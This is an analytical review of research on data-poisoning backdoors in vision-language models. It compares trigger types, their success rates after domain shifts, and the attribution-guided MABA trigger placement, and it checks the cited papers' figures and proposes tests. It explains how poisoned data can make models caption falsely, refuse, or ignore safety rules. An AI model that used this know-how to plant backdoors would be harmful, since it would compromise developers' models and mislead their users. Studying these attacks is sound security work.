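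That stability may depend on a high poisoning rate and on the details of the trigger. *VL-Trojan* tested both attacks on OpenFlamingo with the same captioning data and a 0.5% poisoning rate. BadNets succeeded on 37.3% of COCO photographs in *VL-Trojan* and 24.1% in the 2024 version of the domain-shift study, while Blended succeeded on 30.7% and 92.1%, respectively. The 61-point gap for Blended is surprising because the two papers have authors in common, but differences in noise strength or training settings could account for much of it, so it cannot serve as an estimate of random variation. BadNets did slightly better than Blended in *VL-Trojan*, so Blended's advantage at low poisoning rates is not a fixed property of the two methods.

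### Do static triggers travel best?

Based on these results and their tests of text triggers, Liang and colleagues argue that triggers carry over best if they depend on neither the model nor the data and have a distinctive pattern. The image results give little support to the claim that independence from the model and data helps.

BadNets and Blended are both independent of the model and the image, but one kept almost all of its success and the other lost most of it. After Expressionism training, BadNets did worse than LowFrequency, InputAware and DualKey, none of which is classed as static. After Realism training, it did better than LowFrequency and InputAware but still worse than DualKey. A rule that uses a trigger's family to predict how well it survives a change of style should get most of these comparisons right.

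Averages by family don't help much either. After Expressionism training, the two static triggers kept an average of 54% of their original success on COCO, the content-aware ones 29%, and the model-adaptive ones 81%, counting DualKey's improvement as 100%. After Realism training, the averages were 56%, 1% and 33%. Static triggers therefore rank second after Expressionism training and first after Realism training, but Blended accounts for nearly all of their average both times. With only two attacks in each family, replacing one could change the order. LowFrequency, which could count as a third static trigger, did very badly after Realism training.

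The second part of the rule, about distinctive patterns, is partly meant to account for BadNets. Liang and colleagues support it by citing the failure of BadNets and the success of GCG, a text trigger made of unusual symbols. GCG succeeded in over 99% of cases with a poisoning rate of 0.5% and only six characters. But GCG belongs to the model-adaptive family, because it finds its symbols using the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output. Its success may be evidence that distinctive triggers carry over well, but it is evidence against the idea that triggers must be independent of the model.

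The rule also lacks a separate measure of distinctiveness. A square of pure noise on a ski slope looks distinctive to a person, arguably more so than faint grain over the whole picture. If BadNets counts as indistinct only because it failed, no result could disprove the rule. A useful version would measure how strongly each trigger changes the vision encoder's features before any poisoning, then predict which backdoors will survive.

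Ease of learning is a more promising predictor, because it can be measured on the original images before any change of style. At a 0.1% poisoning rate, Blended succeeded on 44.9% of COCO photographs, while every other attack was below 1%. WaNet was the slowest to learn, with a success rate of 0.7% even at a 1% poisoning rate. Blended survived the change of style and WaNet did not, as ease of learning would predict, but BadNets does not fit the pattern. It was the second easiest to learn at poisoning rates of 0.5% and 1%, but kept less of its success under Expressionism than any other trigger except WaNet.

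*BackdoorVLM*, an independent comparison, also found Blended more effective than a small patch, though it did not deliberately change the domain. It covers two models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, and five attack goals, such as making the model refuse to answer or ignore its safety rules. At a poisoning rate of about 1%, Blended had the higher success rate in all ten combinations of model and goal. For the refusal goal, Blended succeeded in 97.3% of cases on LLaVA-1.5 and 64.3% on Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 0% and 5.2% for the patch. The patch reached 99.3% on LLaVA-1.5 when the poisoning rate was 5%, so it seems to need more poisoned examples.

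The area a trigger covers cannot alone explain these results, although *BackdoorVLM* proposes that models more easily associate changes to a large area of the picture with the attacker's answer. The benchmark also includes SIG, which lays a fixed pattern of waves over the entire image. SIG covers as much of the picture as Blended does, but it never produced the refusal on LLaVA-1.5 and did so in only 14.0% of cases on Qwen2.5-VL. In *VL-Trojan*, SIG succeeded on 0.9% of COCO photographs at a 0.5% rate. A large static trigger can therefore fail even when the training and test images are of the same kind.

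BadNets and Blended differ in size, opacity and position. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, the usual input size for this CLIP encoder, the BadNets square covers about half a per cent of the picture, hides whatever is underneath and appears in a different place each time. Blended changes every pixel but leaves the picture visible, and its position is always the same. Liang and colleagues did not vary these properties separately for the two triggers, so we cannot tell which one protected Blended. Retraining BadNets with the square in a fixed corner, or with a much larger square, would be an easy first step towards finding out.

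## Why a trigger fails to carry over

BadNets and Blended are both patterns of random noise, yet the change of style nearly destroyed one and barely affected the other. Liang and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the model ties the trigger to the style of its training images, so after training on Expressionism images it responds to a noise square on a painting but not on a photograph. The other is that the trigger competes with the rest of the picture. The square is evidence for a banana caption and the ski slope is evidence for a caption about skiing, so the attack fails whenever the slope influences the answer more.

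A simple formula helps to tell the two apart. Let $T(x)$ be how strongly the trigger on a picture $x$ pushes the model towards the banana caption, and let $C(x)$ be how strongly everything else in the picture pushes it towards an ordinary one. The attack succeeds when

$$T(x)-C(x)>0$$

The formula shows how the explanations differ, although a real network does not compute $T$ and $C$ as separate numbers. If the model associates the trigger with a style, $T$ is large on restyled pictures and small on photographs. If a competing signal outweighs the trigger, $T$ is about the same on both and $C$ is larger on photographs, perhaps because the model's original training included so many of them. A success rate only measures how often the difference is positive, so a low rate fits either explanation, and both could be true at once. Neither explanation applies if the model never learned the trigger,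 which may be what happened with WaNet.

### A similar problem in classifiers

Earlier research on image classifiers found a similar problem. *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* (2023) considers an attacker who can poison part of a public dataset but cannot access the developer's private data. Existing attacks become weaker when the attacker has too few examples, examples of only some classes, or examples from another domain. The paper attributes this to entanglement, meaning the network uses both the trigger and the poisoned picture's ordinary features to reach the attacker's answer. If the user's picture lacks those features, the trigger alone may not produce that answer.

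The mixing experiment on VLMs probably leaves out the case in which the poisoned pictures come from one domain and the developer's clean pictures from another. *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* addresses a similar case and proposes that the attacker either suppress the ordinary features of the poisoned pictures or strengthen the features that the trigger produces. Either remedy could make a failing attack work whichever explanation is right, so its success would not show why the attack had failed.

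### What each explanation predicts

Some tests could separate the two explanations. The table assumes a model tuned on restyled pictures that carry the BadNets square.

| Test | If the model ties the square to the style | If the square competes with the content |
|---|---|---|
| Put the square on restyled test pictures | The attack works | The attack works, provided restyled content has less influence |
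| Put the square on photographs with little content, such as a blank wall | The attack still fails | The attack works |
| Train on many styles, but no photographs | The attack works better on photographs | Little changes |
| Add a few poisoned photographs and many clean ones | The attack works on photographs | Little changes, or the attack gets weaker |

The mixing experiment resembles the test with a few poisoned photographs. BadNets recovered when original photographs made up only 2% of the Expressionism mixture. Most of those photographs probably had ordinary captions, which should have strengthened the model's ordinary response to photographs. $C$ therefore probably did not fall, so $T$ must have risen a lot. This is the best evidence that the model had tied the square to the restyled pictures, although it may have tied it to subtle marks left by Stable Diffusion rather than to the style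 itself.

Competition may still affect how large $T$ has to be. In both fully restyled models and both 98% mixtures, BadNets succeeded more often on Flickr30K than on COCO, by 5 to 24 percentage points. The training pictures came from COCO, so the model probably recognizes COCO scenes more confidently, which should make a competing trigger more successful on Flickr30K. If the trigger were tied to the style instead, there should be no such gap, since both collections consist of photographs. But InputAware showed a large gap in the opposite direction after Expressionism training, so the evidence for competition is weak.

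The model may tie the BadNets square to the style because it never has to separate the two when every training image is restyled. Liang and colleagues instead attribute the tie to the trigger's simplicity, which seems doubtful because Blended's noise is hardly more complex.

The same is true of Blended, however, so style alone doesn't explain why that trigger survives. Noise over the whole picture may hide much of the difference in texture between a painting and a photograph, which would give the two more similar features in the vision encoder once they carry the trigger. Comparing the encoder's features for triggered photographs and triggered restyled pictures would test this.

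The competition explanation accounts for Blended more directly. According to Liang and colleagues, the overlay suppresses the influence of the picture's ordinary content, so less of that content competes with the trigger. They do not measure this effect separately. One could easily test it by having an unpoisoned model caption photographs with and without the overlay. If the captions were equally good, suppression could not explain much.

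### Heatmaps of the BadNets square

To see what the poisoned models respond to, Liang and colleagues used RISE, a method that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in 2018. RISE makes many copies of a picture, hides random parts of each copy and records how the model's output changes. The importance of a pixel $p$ is roughly the average output score over the copies in which that pixel stays visible:

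$$S(p)\approx\frac{1}{N\bar m}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x\odot M_i)\,M_i(p)$$

Here $M_i$ is the $i$-th random mask, $N$ is the number of masks, $\bar m$ is the average share of the picture that a mask leaves visible, and $f$ is the score that RISE tracks. RISE needs no access to the model's internals. The main paper calls the results class activation maps, which come from a different technique that uses a network's internal layers, but the supplementary material names RISE as the method.

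For each style, the heatmaps cover a model tuned on original images and tested on photographs, and a second model tuned on restyled images and tested on both restyled pictures and photographs. The attack fails when the second model is tested on photographs. Liang and colleagues report that the square still draws some of the model's attention in this case, but less than on the restyled pictures, and that the model responds more to the rest of the scene.

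Both explanations predict this. The square should matter less on a photograph if the model has tied it to a painted background, and the scene should matter more if its influence on the output outweighs the square's. The heatmaps suggest that the model still detects the square in these photographs, which rules out the simplest explanation for those failures.

The heatmap's meaning depends on which score $f$ represents, and Liang and colleagues do not say. For a captioning model, $f$ could be the probability of the word "banana" or the probability of the caption that the model actually wrote. If it is the probability of the written caption, the heatmap for a failed attack shows which parts of the image contributed to a caption about skiing. The ski slope will then dominate the map almost by definition, and the map would not explain why the attack failed.

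The square is also too small for a RISE heatmap to separate it cleanly from its surroundings. The original version of RISE builds masks from a 7×7 grid, so each cell is 32 pixels wide on a 224-pixel picture, while the square is only 16 pixels wide. Most masks therefore hide or reveal the square together with some of the area around it.

A few heatmaps also cannot show how common a pattern is. Comparing average heatmaps for several hundred of the Expressionism model's successes on photographs and several hundred of its failures would show whether attention to the square differs between the two groups.

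The masked copies that RISE creates could provide a more useful test than its heatmaps. Some copies show the square but hide most of the scene. If banana captions became common for those copies, that would be evidence of competition. If they stayed rare, a tie to the style would be more likely. Masked photographs are unnatural inputs for a model, so a check with intact pictures of blank walls would still be useful.

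*BackdoorVLM* includes Grad-CAM heatmaps of working backdoors, with no change of domain. Grad-CAM uses gradients to estimate which parts of the vision encoder's features affect the output. The heatmaps show two pictures given to LLaVA-1.5 models with backdoors that make them refuse to answer. The poisoned models spread their attention more thinly over the main objects than the clean model does. Their attention is sharply concentrated on the patch in the patch attack and more diffuse in the Blended attack, which in this benchmark overlays a faint Hello Kitty picture rather than noise.

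The heatmaps show less attention to the main objects, as one would expect if the trigger competes with them. But they come from attacks that succeeded on pictures similar to the training data, so they don't show why a backdoor fails.

*BackdoorVLM* suggests that Blended may need only part of its pattern to activate the backdoor. This could help it carry over to a new domain, because if a new background disrupts the overlay in some places, the rest may still be enough. A small square lacks this redundancy. Putting the Blended pattern on only a quarter of each test picture would show whether part of it is enough. Repeating a pattern across the picture does not make it easy to learn, though. SIG's waves cover the full image, but they failed to make LLaVA-1.5 refuse at a poisoning rate of about 1%. At 5%, they succeeded in 98.8% of cases.

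### Changing the answers instead of the images

Much of the published evidence for competition comes from an experiment that varied the training answers but kept the same pictures. Liang and colleagues used a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to shorten the answers in one set and lengthen them in another. In their example, "The picture depicts a joyful scene of farmers harvesting apples" becomes "Farmers joyfully harvest apples" in the short set. The long version adds that the farmers are working together in a lush orchard. The researchers poisoned 5% of each set, tuned OpenFlamingo on it and tested the tuned model on photographs.

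In the 2025 paper, they report that changing the answers helped all attacks. They conclude that a trigger gains influence when the model relies less on the ordinary content of the picture. The success rates on COCO in the 2024 version do not support the claim about all attacks:

| Attack | Original answers | Shortened answers | Lengthened answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.52% | 98.68% | 94.82% |
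| Blended | 99.82% | 99.86% | 99.74% |
| LowFrequency | 90.52% | 92.50% | 80.88% |
| WaNet | 70.22% | 93.98% | 90.66% |
| InputAware | 53.20% | 80.84% | 45.10% |
| DualKey | 76.72% | 2.20% | 95.46% |

Six of the twelve rates with changed answers are higher than the original rate and six are lower. The largest change is DualKey's fall to 2.20% with shortened answers. DualKey varied so much in the mixing experiment that this may be a bad run, but then its rise to 95.46% with lengthened answers is no more reliable. The 2025 paper describes the text attack StyleBkd as ineffective after the answers changed.

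LowFrequency's supposed improvement depends on the baseline problem from the image experiment. The 2024 version reports a positive score for LowFrequency on both sets of answers, but those scores are correct only if its baseline success rate was 70.22%, which is WaNet's figure. Compared with its own printed baseline, LowFrequency gained two percentage points with shortened answers and lost almost ten with lengthened ones. WaNet gained more than 20 points with both sets. WaNet also beat its baseline when a fifth of the training images were restyled, so that baseline may have been low by chance.

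The labels on the two sets of answers are also uncertain. In the 2024 version, InputAware succeeded on 78.8% of Flickr30K photographs with shortened answers and 26.1% with lengthened ones. The supplementary material for the 2025 paper reverses these figures, along with those for Blended, LowFrequency and WaNet. The CIDEr scores moved with the success rates, so someone probably swapped the column headings.

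The 2024 labels are more likely to be right. They match the main 2025 paper, which states that InputAware improved notably with shortened answers. The supplement's text also gives StyleBkd's two success rates in the reverse order from its table. But its discussion of InputAware follows the table and contradicts the main paper, explaining that shortened answers should weaken the attack because they contain less meaning for the trigger to connect with.

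If the 2024 labels are correct, answer length may explain InputAware's results more simply than competition does. Training code for language models often averages the error over the tokens in a batch, which gives longer answers more weight. The banana caption "A banana is placed unexpectedly on the ground" has 8 words. The example answer about the farmers has 4 words in its short form, 10 in the original and 17 in the long form. If these lengths were typical, poisoned examples making up 5% of the dataset would contain 9.5% of the words in the short set, 4.0% in the original and 2.4% in the long set.

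Shortening the clean answers would then have much the same effect as raising the poisoning rate. The success rates of InputAware (81%, 53% and 45%) and LowFrequency (93%, 91% and 81%) follow this order, but those of WaNet and DualKey do not. Liang and colleagues do not describe how they averaged the error, so this explanation is only a possibility. They could test it by giving poisoned and clean examples fixed shares of the total weight.

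Shortened answers reduced the average CIDEr score on COCO to 80.5, below the 83.2 that followed Expressionism training, but BadNets still succeeded on 98.7% of photographs. Since a model can produce lower-scoring captions and still respond to the square, the damage to BadNets seems to be specific to the change in the images. However, CIDEr may have fallen partly because very short captions resemble human ones less, so the two drops in score may not reflect the same loss of ability.

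### CLIP scores as a measure of competition

Liang and colleagues also looked for signs of competition in CLIP's similarity scores, which measure how well pictures match text. They compared how these scores changed for clean and poisoned examples after the answers changed. A positive total means that the clean examples' scores fell more. The totals were 94.15 for InputAware, 28.82 for DualKey, 15.75 for WaNet and −269.22 for StyleBkd. The three image-based attacks with positive totals did better after some change of answers, while StyleBkd failed. Liang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had come to favour the triggers over the clean content.

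The totals look large because they appear to be sums over many examples. The plots cover about 20,000 examples, so the average difference per example would be about 0.005 for InputAware and 0.0008 for WaNet. CLIP similarities in the same paper's plots of the whole dataset range from 0 to about 0.25. Differences this small could still be real, but the paper reports no margin of error for them.

It is also unclear what the scores measure. CLIP is a separate model, so its similarity scores do not directly show what the poisoned VLM relies on. If CLIP compares each picture with the answer from the training data, the VLM does not affect the score. If CLIP compares the picture with the VLM's own output, a more successful attack should usually lower the total rather than raise it, because a banana caption fits few photographs and so reduces the scores for triggered pictures.

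Four attacks are too few to establish a relationship, especially since Liang and colleagues chose them for their extreme results. The 2024 version presents WaNet as gaining the least from shortened answers, but that claim relies on the doubtful baseline. WaNet gained 24 points against its own printed baseline, close to InputAware's 28. The most informative missing score is DualKey's with shortened answers. If competition explains the results, DualKey's total should be strongly negative, because that attack almost completely failed.

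### Weakening the picture on purpose

A better test of competition would be to weaken the picture directly and see whether the attack improves. In the 2024 version, Liang and colleagues tried something close to this with a trigger called OursFrequency. It shifts the picture's colours towards yellow. It also halves the strength of the fine detail and adds a little noise, both to reduce the influence of the original content.

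OursFrequency carried over much better than LowFrequency, the trigger it builds on. After Expressionism training, it succeeded on 81.6% of COCO photographs, compared with 51.5% for LowFrequency. After Realism training, the rates were 58.8% and 1.0%. Competition could explain the improvement, but so could OursFrequency's yellow tint, which LowFrequency lacks and which is an obvious cue for a banana.

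The loss of fine detail may make the objects in a photograph harder to recognize, which would reduce $C$. It may also make the photograph look more like the smooth pictures that Stable Diffusion produces, which would increase $T$ if the model had associated the trigger with those pictures. Photographs of blank walls would help separate these two effects, because they contain few objects to compete with the trigger but still have the texture of a photograph.

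## Placing the trigger by attribution

OursFrequency degraded the whole picture to give its trigger an advantage. In the 2025 paper, Liang and colleagues' multimodal attribution backdoor attack (MABA) instead puts the trigger on the parts of the picture that support the correct answer. Despite its name, MABA changes only the image, but a variant called MABA* also changes the text.

The reasoning follows from the two explanations of why triggers fail. If a pattern is rare in every kind of image, the model can learn to respond to it without relying on the style of the training pictures. If the pattern also covers the skiers, the picture contains less evidence for a caption about skiing. In the earlier formula, a mark on a skier should both increase $T$, the push towards the banana caption, and reduce $C$, the push towards an ordinary caption, while a mark on the empty sky would only increase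 $T$.

### The yellow ovals

The trigger is a grid of semi-transparent yellow ovals. According to the supplementary material, each oval is 10 pixels wide and 20 pixels high, and the ovals repeat at 30-pixel intervals. The full grid covers about 17% of a picture if 30 pixels is the distance between centres, or about 8% if it is the gap between neighbouring ovals. A mask removes the ovals outside the chosen regions. The BadNets square is much smaller than the full grid, so the two triggers probably differ a lot in size as well as in position.

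Liang and colleagues say that shape bias in VLMs inspired the ovals. A model with a shape bias recognizes objects more by outline than by texture, so it would classify a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as a cat. Restyling an image changes textures more than outlines, so a simple shape seems a sensible trigger.

The argument is weak because shape bias concerns how models recognize whole objects. Dozens of small, identical, evenly spaced ovals are arguably closer to a texture than to a shape. The colour may also matter more than the outline, and the published experiments do not compare the ovals with yellow squares or blue ovals.

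In the 2024 version, Liang and colleagues drew a single large oval in the same yellow at the centre of each picture and intended it to look like a banana. The oval was a quarter of the picture's width and an eighth of its height, or about 2.5% of its area. The 2025 paper no longer mentions the resemblance, but if the model already associates yellow ovals with bananas, the trigger is not independent of the target answer.

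The tests with other target words suggest that the trigger doesn't need to resemble the target, at least when the style of the pictures doesn't change. The table in the supplementary material does not name the attack used in those tests. Its "banana" row has the same success rate (96.46%) and CIDEr score (87.52) as the single central oval in the 2024 version, so the trigger was probably that oval. It worked equally well for "chair" and "weapon", which look nothing like a yellow oval. Repeating the test after training on restyled pictures would show whether the resemblance helps the trigger work across styles.

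### Finding the regions that support an answer

MABA chooses where to put the ovals using an attribution method that Chen, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Less is More* (2024) to explain the decisions of image classifiers. Attribution methods estimate how much each part of an image contributes to a model's output. This one looks for a small set of regions that together account for the decision.

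The method divides the image into a grid of squares and ranks them by importance using an existing attribution method. It then groups squares of similar rank into regions, even if the squares are far apart. For photographs of birds, Chen and colleagues used a 10-by-10 grid, grouped into 25 regions of four squares each.

They then give every possible set of regions $S$ a score:

$$F(S)=\underbrace{1-u(S)}_{\text{confidence}}+\underbrace{\sum_{r\in S}\min_{r'\in S,\,r'\neq r}d(r,r')}_{\text{effectiveness}}+\underbrace{\cos\big(E(S),t\big)}_{\text{consistency}}+\underbrace{1-\cos\big(E(x\setminus S),t\big)}_{\text{collaboration}}$$

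Here $E$ is a network that turns a picture into features, and $t$ is the set of features that represents the decision. The four parts reward different properties:

- Confidence is high if the model is sure about a picture that shows only the chosen regions. The term $u(S)$ is its uncertainty.
- Effectiveness is high if the chosen regions differ from one another. The distance $d$ compares the features of two regions.
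- Consistency is high if the chosen regions alone resemble the target $t$.
- Collaboration is high if the rest of the picture, $x\setminus S$, no longer resembles $t$.

Chen and colleagues designed the score to be submodular, which means that it has diminishing returns. For any set $A$ inside a larger set $B$, and any region $r$ outside $B$,

$$F(A\cup\{r\})-F(A)\;\geq\;F(B\cup\{r\})-F(B)$$

A second patch of snow, for example, should add less to the score once the set already contains snow.

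Checking every combination of 25 regions would mean scoring more than 33 million sets, so the method uses greedy selection. It starts with an empty set, adds the region that increases the score most, and repeats until it has a preset number of regions. If a function is submodular and never falls as the set grows, a theorem guarantees that greedy selection reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible score.

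It is doubtful that this guarantee applies here. The proof by Chen and colleagues assumes that each region is small enough to leave three of the four scores almost unchanged, and that every added region helps to explain the decision. Without the second assumption, adding a region can lower effectiveness. For example, if the features of two regions are 90 degrees apart, their cosine distance is 1 and effectiveness is 2. Adding a third region halfway between them reduces each region's distance to its nearest neighbor to 0.29, and effectiveness drops to 0.88. Greedy selection may still find useful regions in such cases, but it is no longer guaranteed to reach the 63% figure.

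Liang and colleagues adapt the method in two ways. They use CLIP to score the regions, so a question and its answer can take the place of a classifier's category. They also replace the preset number of regions with a stopping rule:

$$k^*=\min\{k:\Delta F(k)\approx 0\ \text{ and }\ \Delta F(k+1)\leq\Delta F(k)\}$$

$\Delta F(k)$ is the increase in the score from adding the $k$-th region. Selection stops once a new region adds almost nothing and the next would add no more than it did. The second condition is redundant if the score is submodular, because the gains from greedy selection then never rise. The paper does not specify how close to zero a gain must be, which affects how much of the picture the trigger covers.

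### From two selections to one mask

The method runs twice on each picture. One run selects regions that support the correct answer and produces the mask $m^c$. The other selects regions that support the attacker's answer and produces $m^p$. The final mask keeps the regions that appear only in the first:

$$m=m^c-(m^c\cap m^p)$$

The subtraction is meant to spare anything that already helps the attacker. Covering a yellow, banana-like object would remove evidence for the banana caption.

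Suppose someone cuts a ski photograph into nine regions, numbered row by row. The correct answer is "people skiing on a snowy slope". The gains in this table are invented.

| Region | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sky | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 2. Mountain peak | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 (chosen) |
| 3. Sky | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
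| 4. Skier in a yellow jacket | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.14 (chosen) | – |
| 5. Skier in a red jacket | 0.40 (chosen) | – | – | – |
| 6. Trees | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 7. Snow in shadow | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 8. Snow in sunlight | 0.25 | 0.24 (chosen) | – | – |
| 9. Yellow trail sign | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The skier in red comes first. The skier in yellow would have added almost as much at the start, but adds only 0.15 once the set contains a skier, so the sunlit snow comes second. Once the sunlit snow is in the set, the shaded snow adds almost nothing. The fourth choice, the mountain peak, adds only 0.01, and selection stops. Taken literally, the published formula keeps this last region, so $m^c$ contains regions 2, 4, 5 and 8.

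Suppose the run for "a banana" selects the yellow jacket, the trail sign and finally the trees, with another gain of 0.01. Only region 4 is in both sets. The final mask is therefore regions 2, 5 and 8, and the ovals go on the middle column of the picture.

The example also shows a problem with the method, which leaves the skier in yellow and the shaded snow uncovered. Together they still justify a caption about skiing. Diminishing returns help keep an explanation short by avoiding repetition, but an attacker who wants to suppress the correct answer has to cover the repeated evidence too. The collaboration score partly addresses this by accounting for what remains outside the set, but it is only one of four parts, and the subtraction comes afterwards.

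The overlap between the two masks may also be largely unrelated to bananas. Confidence and effectiveness, as Chen and colleagues define them, do not depend on the target answer. If MABA keeps both, a region could enter both selections just because it is visually distinctive. The subtraction would then leave that region uncovered, even though it may well be the main subject of the picture.

### Blending the ovals into the picture

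The last step mixes the pattern $\tau$ into the picture $x$ wherever the mask applies:

$$\hat x=\begin{cases}x & \text{if } m=0\\(1-\alpha)\,x+\alpha\,\tau & \text{if } m>0\end{cases}$$

Liang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5. A snow pixel with RGB values of (240, 240, 250) would mix with the ovals' yellow, (255, 216, 0), to give a pale yellow of about (248, 228, 125).

The trigger's exact appearance depends on details that the formula does not specify. The supplementary material gives the ovals a transparency of 128 on a scale that normally runs to 255. If the code applies this as well as $\alpha$, the ovals are only about a quarter yellow. $\tau$ also needs a value between the ovals. If it is black there, the formula halves the brightness of everything in the mask and turns the snow a dull grey. If it copies the picture there, nothing between the ovals changes.

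The unchanged gaps matter for the claim that the trigger suppresses the content. At least 80% of the pixels in a chosen region stay as they were, and the rest remain partly visible through the ovals. A person could still easily recognize the skier, and the model probably could too. Darkening the whole region would hide more, but then the ovals would not be the only trigger.

MABA* adds punctuation to the user's question. It labels each word's part of speech with a standard language tool, then wraps nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and pronouns in different symbols, so that "Describe the following image" becomes "{Describe} the {following} [\*image\*]". Liang and colleagues choose these symbols because they are rare in training text. They describe the marked words as semantically important, but the algorithm in the supplementary material marks every word of those five types without ranking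 them by importance. As with DualKey, a high success rate for MABA* is weak evidence about the image trigger.

### Does every test picture need its own mask?

As published, the algorithm in the supplementary material takes a single picture, its question and correct answer, and the attacker's version of both. It returns a mask for that picture only. The correct answer for a picture of a ski slope would not identify the important parts of a picture of a kitchen.

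Placing the trigger by attribution requires an answer for each picture. Instruction-tuning datasets already include these answers, but at test time someone has to supply them. Liang and colleagues do not explain how they did this. They may have used the captions people wrote for COCO and Flickr30K. A real attacker could write a caption or get one from another captioning model.

The amount of computation is noticeable but not prohibitive. The example needs at least 54 evaluations of the score, 30 for the correct answer and 24 for the attacker's. Selecting the same numbers of regions from 25 would take 166 evaluations, or 830,000 for 5,000 COCO photographs. Chen and colleagues report that running time grows almost linearly with the number of regions selected. Smaller regions can make the explanation more accurate but slower to compute.

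MABA's bigger restriction is that someone must analyse each picture and edit it before the model receives it, whereas BadNets needs only a fixed square that anyone can paste onto a picture. The trigger's pattern is static in MABA, but its position depends on both the picture's content and CLIP. This fits poorly with the conclusion that triggers generalize best when they are independent of data and models.

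The attacker may be able to skip this step. A model that has seen ovals over many different objects might respond to them anywhere, in which case the full grid would work on any picture. One could check this by training a model with MABA's masks and then testing it with the full grid, with ovals in random regions, and with ovals only outside the mask. If all three worked, the attacker would need attribution only during training, if at all.

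### Can CLIP stand in for the victim model?

Using CLIP is practical because an attacker who only publishes a dataset may not know which model a developer will tune on it. CLIP is also a reasonable guess for the model's vision encoder. According to the supplementary material, OpenFlamingo and Otter, another open VLM, use the same type of CLIP vision encoder, and BLIP-2 uses a larger one.

CLIP and a VLM that shares its encoder may rely on different image regions. CLIP scores a complete text against the image, while a VLM can predict much of its answer from language patterns. For example, after "a man riding a snowboard down a", a VLM can predict "snowy" with little information from the slope in the image. CLIP might therefore give the slope a high score even though the slope has little influence on the VLM's caption.

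Liang and colleagues report no test of whether the image regions that CLIP selects also influence the victim VLM's output, so this link remains an assumption. One could test it by hiding those regions and measuring how much the VLM's probability for the correct caption falls, compared with hiding random regions of the same size.

A change of domain makes the assumption harder to justify. The attacker runs the attribution on restyled pictures during training and on photographs when using the backdoor. If CLIP selects the skier in a photograph but a patch of brushwork in a painting, the ovals will cover different kinds of content. If restyling has blurred away an object that the answer mentions, no region properly supports that part of the answer.

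Chen and colleagues ran their tests on classifiers of faces and birds, mostly a convolutional network called ResNet-101, rather than on CLIP or a captioning model, so the tests don't cover this situation. The best way to choose regions differed even between faces and birds. They measured quality partly with an insertion score, which is the average probability the classifier gives to the correct category as regions are revealed in order of importance. Removing the effectiveness part reduced this score from 0.575 to 0.262 on faces, but only from 0.726 to 0.723 on birds. Settings that work on photographs may therefore need adjusting for paintings or X-rays.

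Attribution is also harder when the model does not recognize the picture. The insertion score was 0.726 for birds that the classifier identified correctly but 0.177 for birds it misidentified, even though the method was given the correct species. Much of this gap is unavoidable, since a classifier that misidentifies a bird gives the correct species a low probability whichever regions are visible. But the same problem could arise with CLIP in an unfamiliar domain, where no part of the picture may provide much support for the correct answer. MABA would then place its ovals more or less arbitrarily. The attack might still succeed because the ovals are easy to detect, but attribution would contribute little to that success.

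## How much attribution-guided placement helps

Liang and colleagues tested MABA by poisoning 5% of the restyled pictures, tuning OpenFlamingo, Otter and BLIP-2 on them, and comparing the backdoors with those of older attacks. Their main result is an average ASR-G of 0.682 for MABA and 0.318 for BadNets. They call this difference of 36.4 percentage points a 36.4% improvement. The table gives their scores under the paper's headings, with a recalculated average in the last column.

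| Attack | Realism, OpenFlamingo | Realism, Otter | Realism, BLIP-2 | Expressionism, OpenFlamingo | Expressionism, Otter | Expressionism, BLIP-2 | Printed mean | Mean of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.986 | 0.985 |
| BadNets | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.318 | 0.267 |
| MABA | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.682 | 0.612 |
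| DualKey | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| MABA* | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.834 | 0.720 |

The printed means are wrong because each averages only the first five scores and omits the sixth, BLIP-2 under Expressionism. With all six scores, MABA's gain over BadNets is 34.5 points, and MABA*'s gain over DualKey is 18.2 points rather than 19.6. Blended, which uses no attribution, has the highest average with either five or six scores.

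The table's style headings are probably swapped too. In the main results for OpenFlamingo, DualKey scored 1.00 after Expressionism training and 0.54 after Realism training, but this table shows the reverse, and Blended's scores are also reversed. With the headings corrected, MABA scored 0.81 on OpenFlamingo after Expressionism training and 0.77 after Realism training.

MABA's advantage over BadNets depends heavily on the model. On OpenFlamingo and Otter, MABA averages 0.80 and BadNets 0.16, a gain of 64 points. On BLIP-2, MABA does worse, averaging about 0.24 against 0.48 for BadNets. But that BadNets average comes from two very different scores, 0.94 and 0.01, and no other attack except Blended scored above 0.26 on BLIP-2. The 0.94 could be a lucky run or a mistake for 0.04. If it should be 0.04, the correction raises MABA's overall gain by 15 points, to 49.5.

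Otter adds little independent evidence because it has the same type of vision encoder and language model as OpenFlamingo. The two models' scores never differ by more than 0.03. That is surprisingly close given DualKey's erratic results in the mixing experiment, but the shared poisoned data and optimized patch might explain it.

Liang and colleagues suggest that BLIP-2 is more robust because tuning changes fewer of its parameters. But BLIP-2 was easy to poison with the original images. In the 2024 version of the study, they report success rates of 99.7% for BadNets and 99.9% for DualKey at a 5% poisoning rate. Caption quality fell in those tests, with CIDEr scores of about 50 for BadNets, 74 for Blended and only 1 for LowFrequency. Tuning BLIP-2 seems to have been unstable, so its results deserve less weight than OpenFlamingo's.

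### Does the placement cause the gain?

MABA and BadNets differ in colour, shape, size and opacity as well as position. To separate the effect of position from the rest, an experiment would need all four combinations of pattern and placement:

| Pattern | Random position | Position chosen by attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Noise square | BadNets | No result |
| Yellow ovals | No result | MABA |

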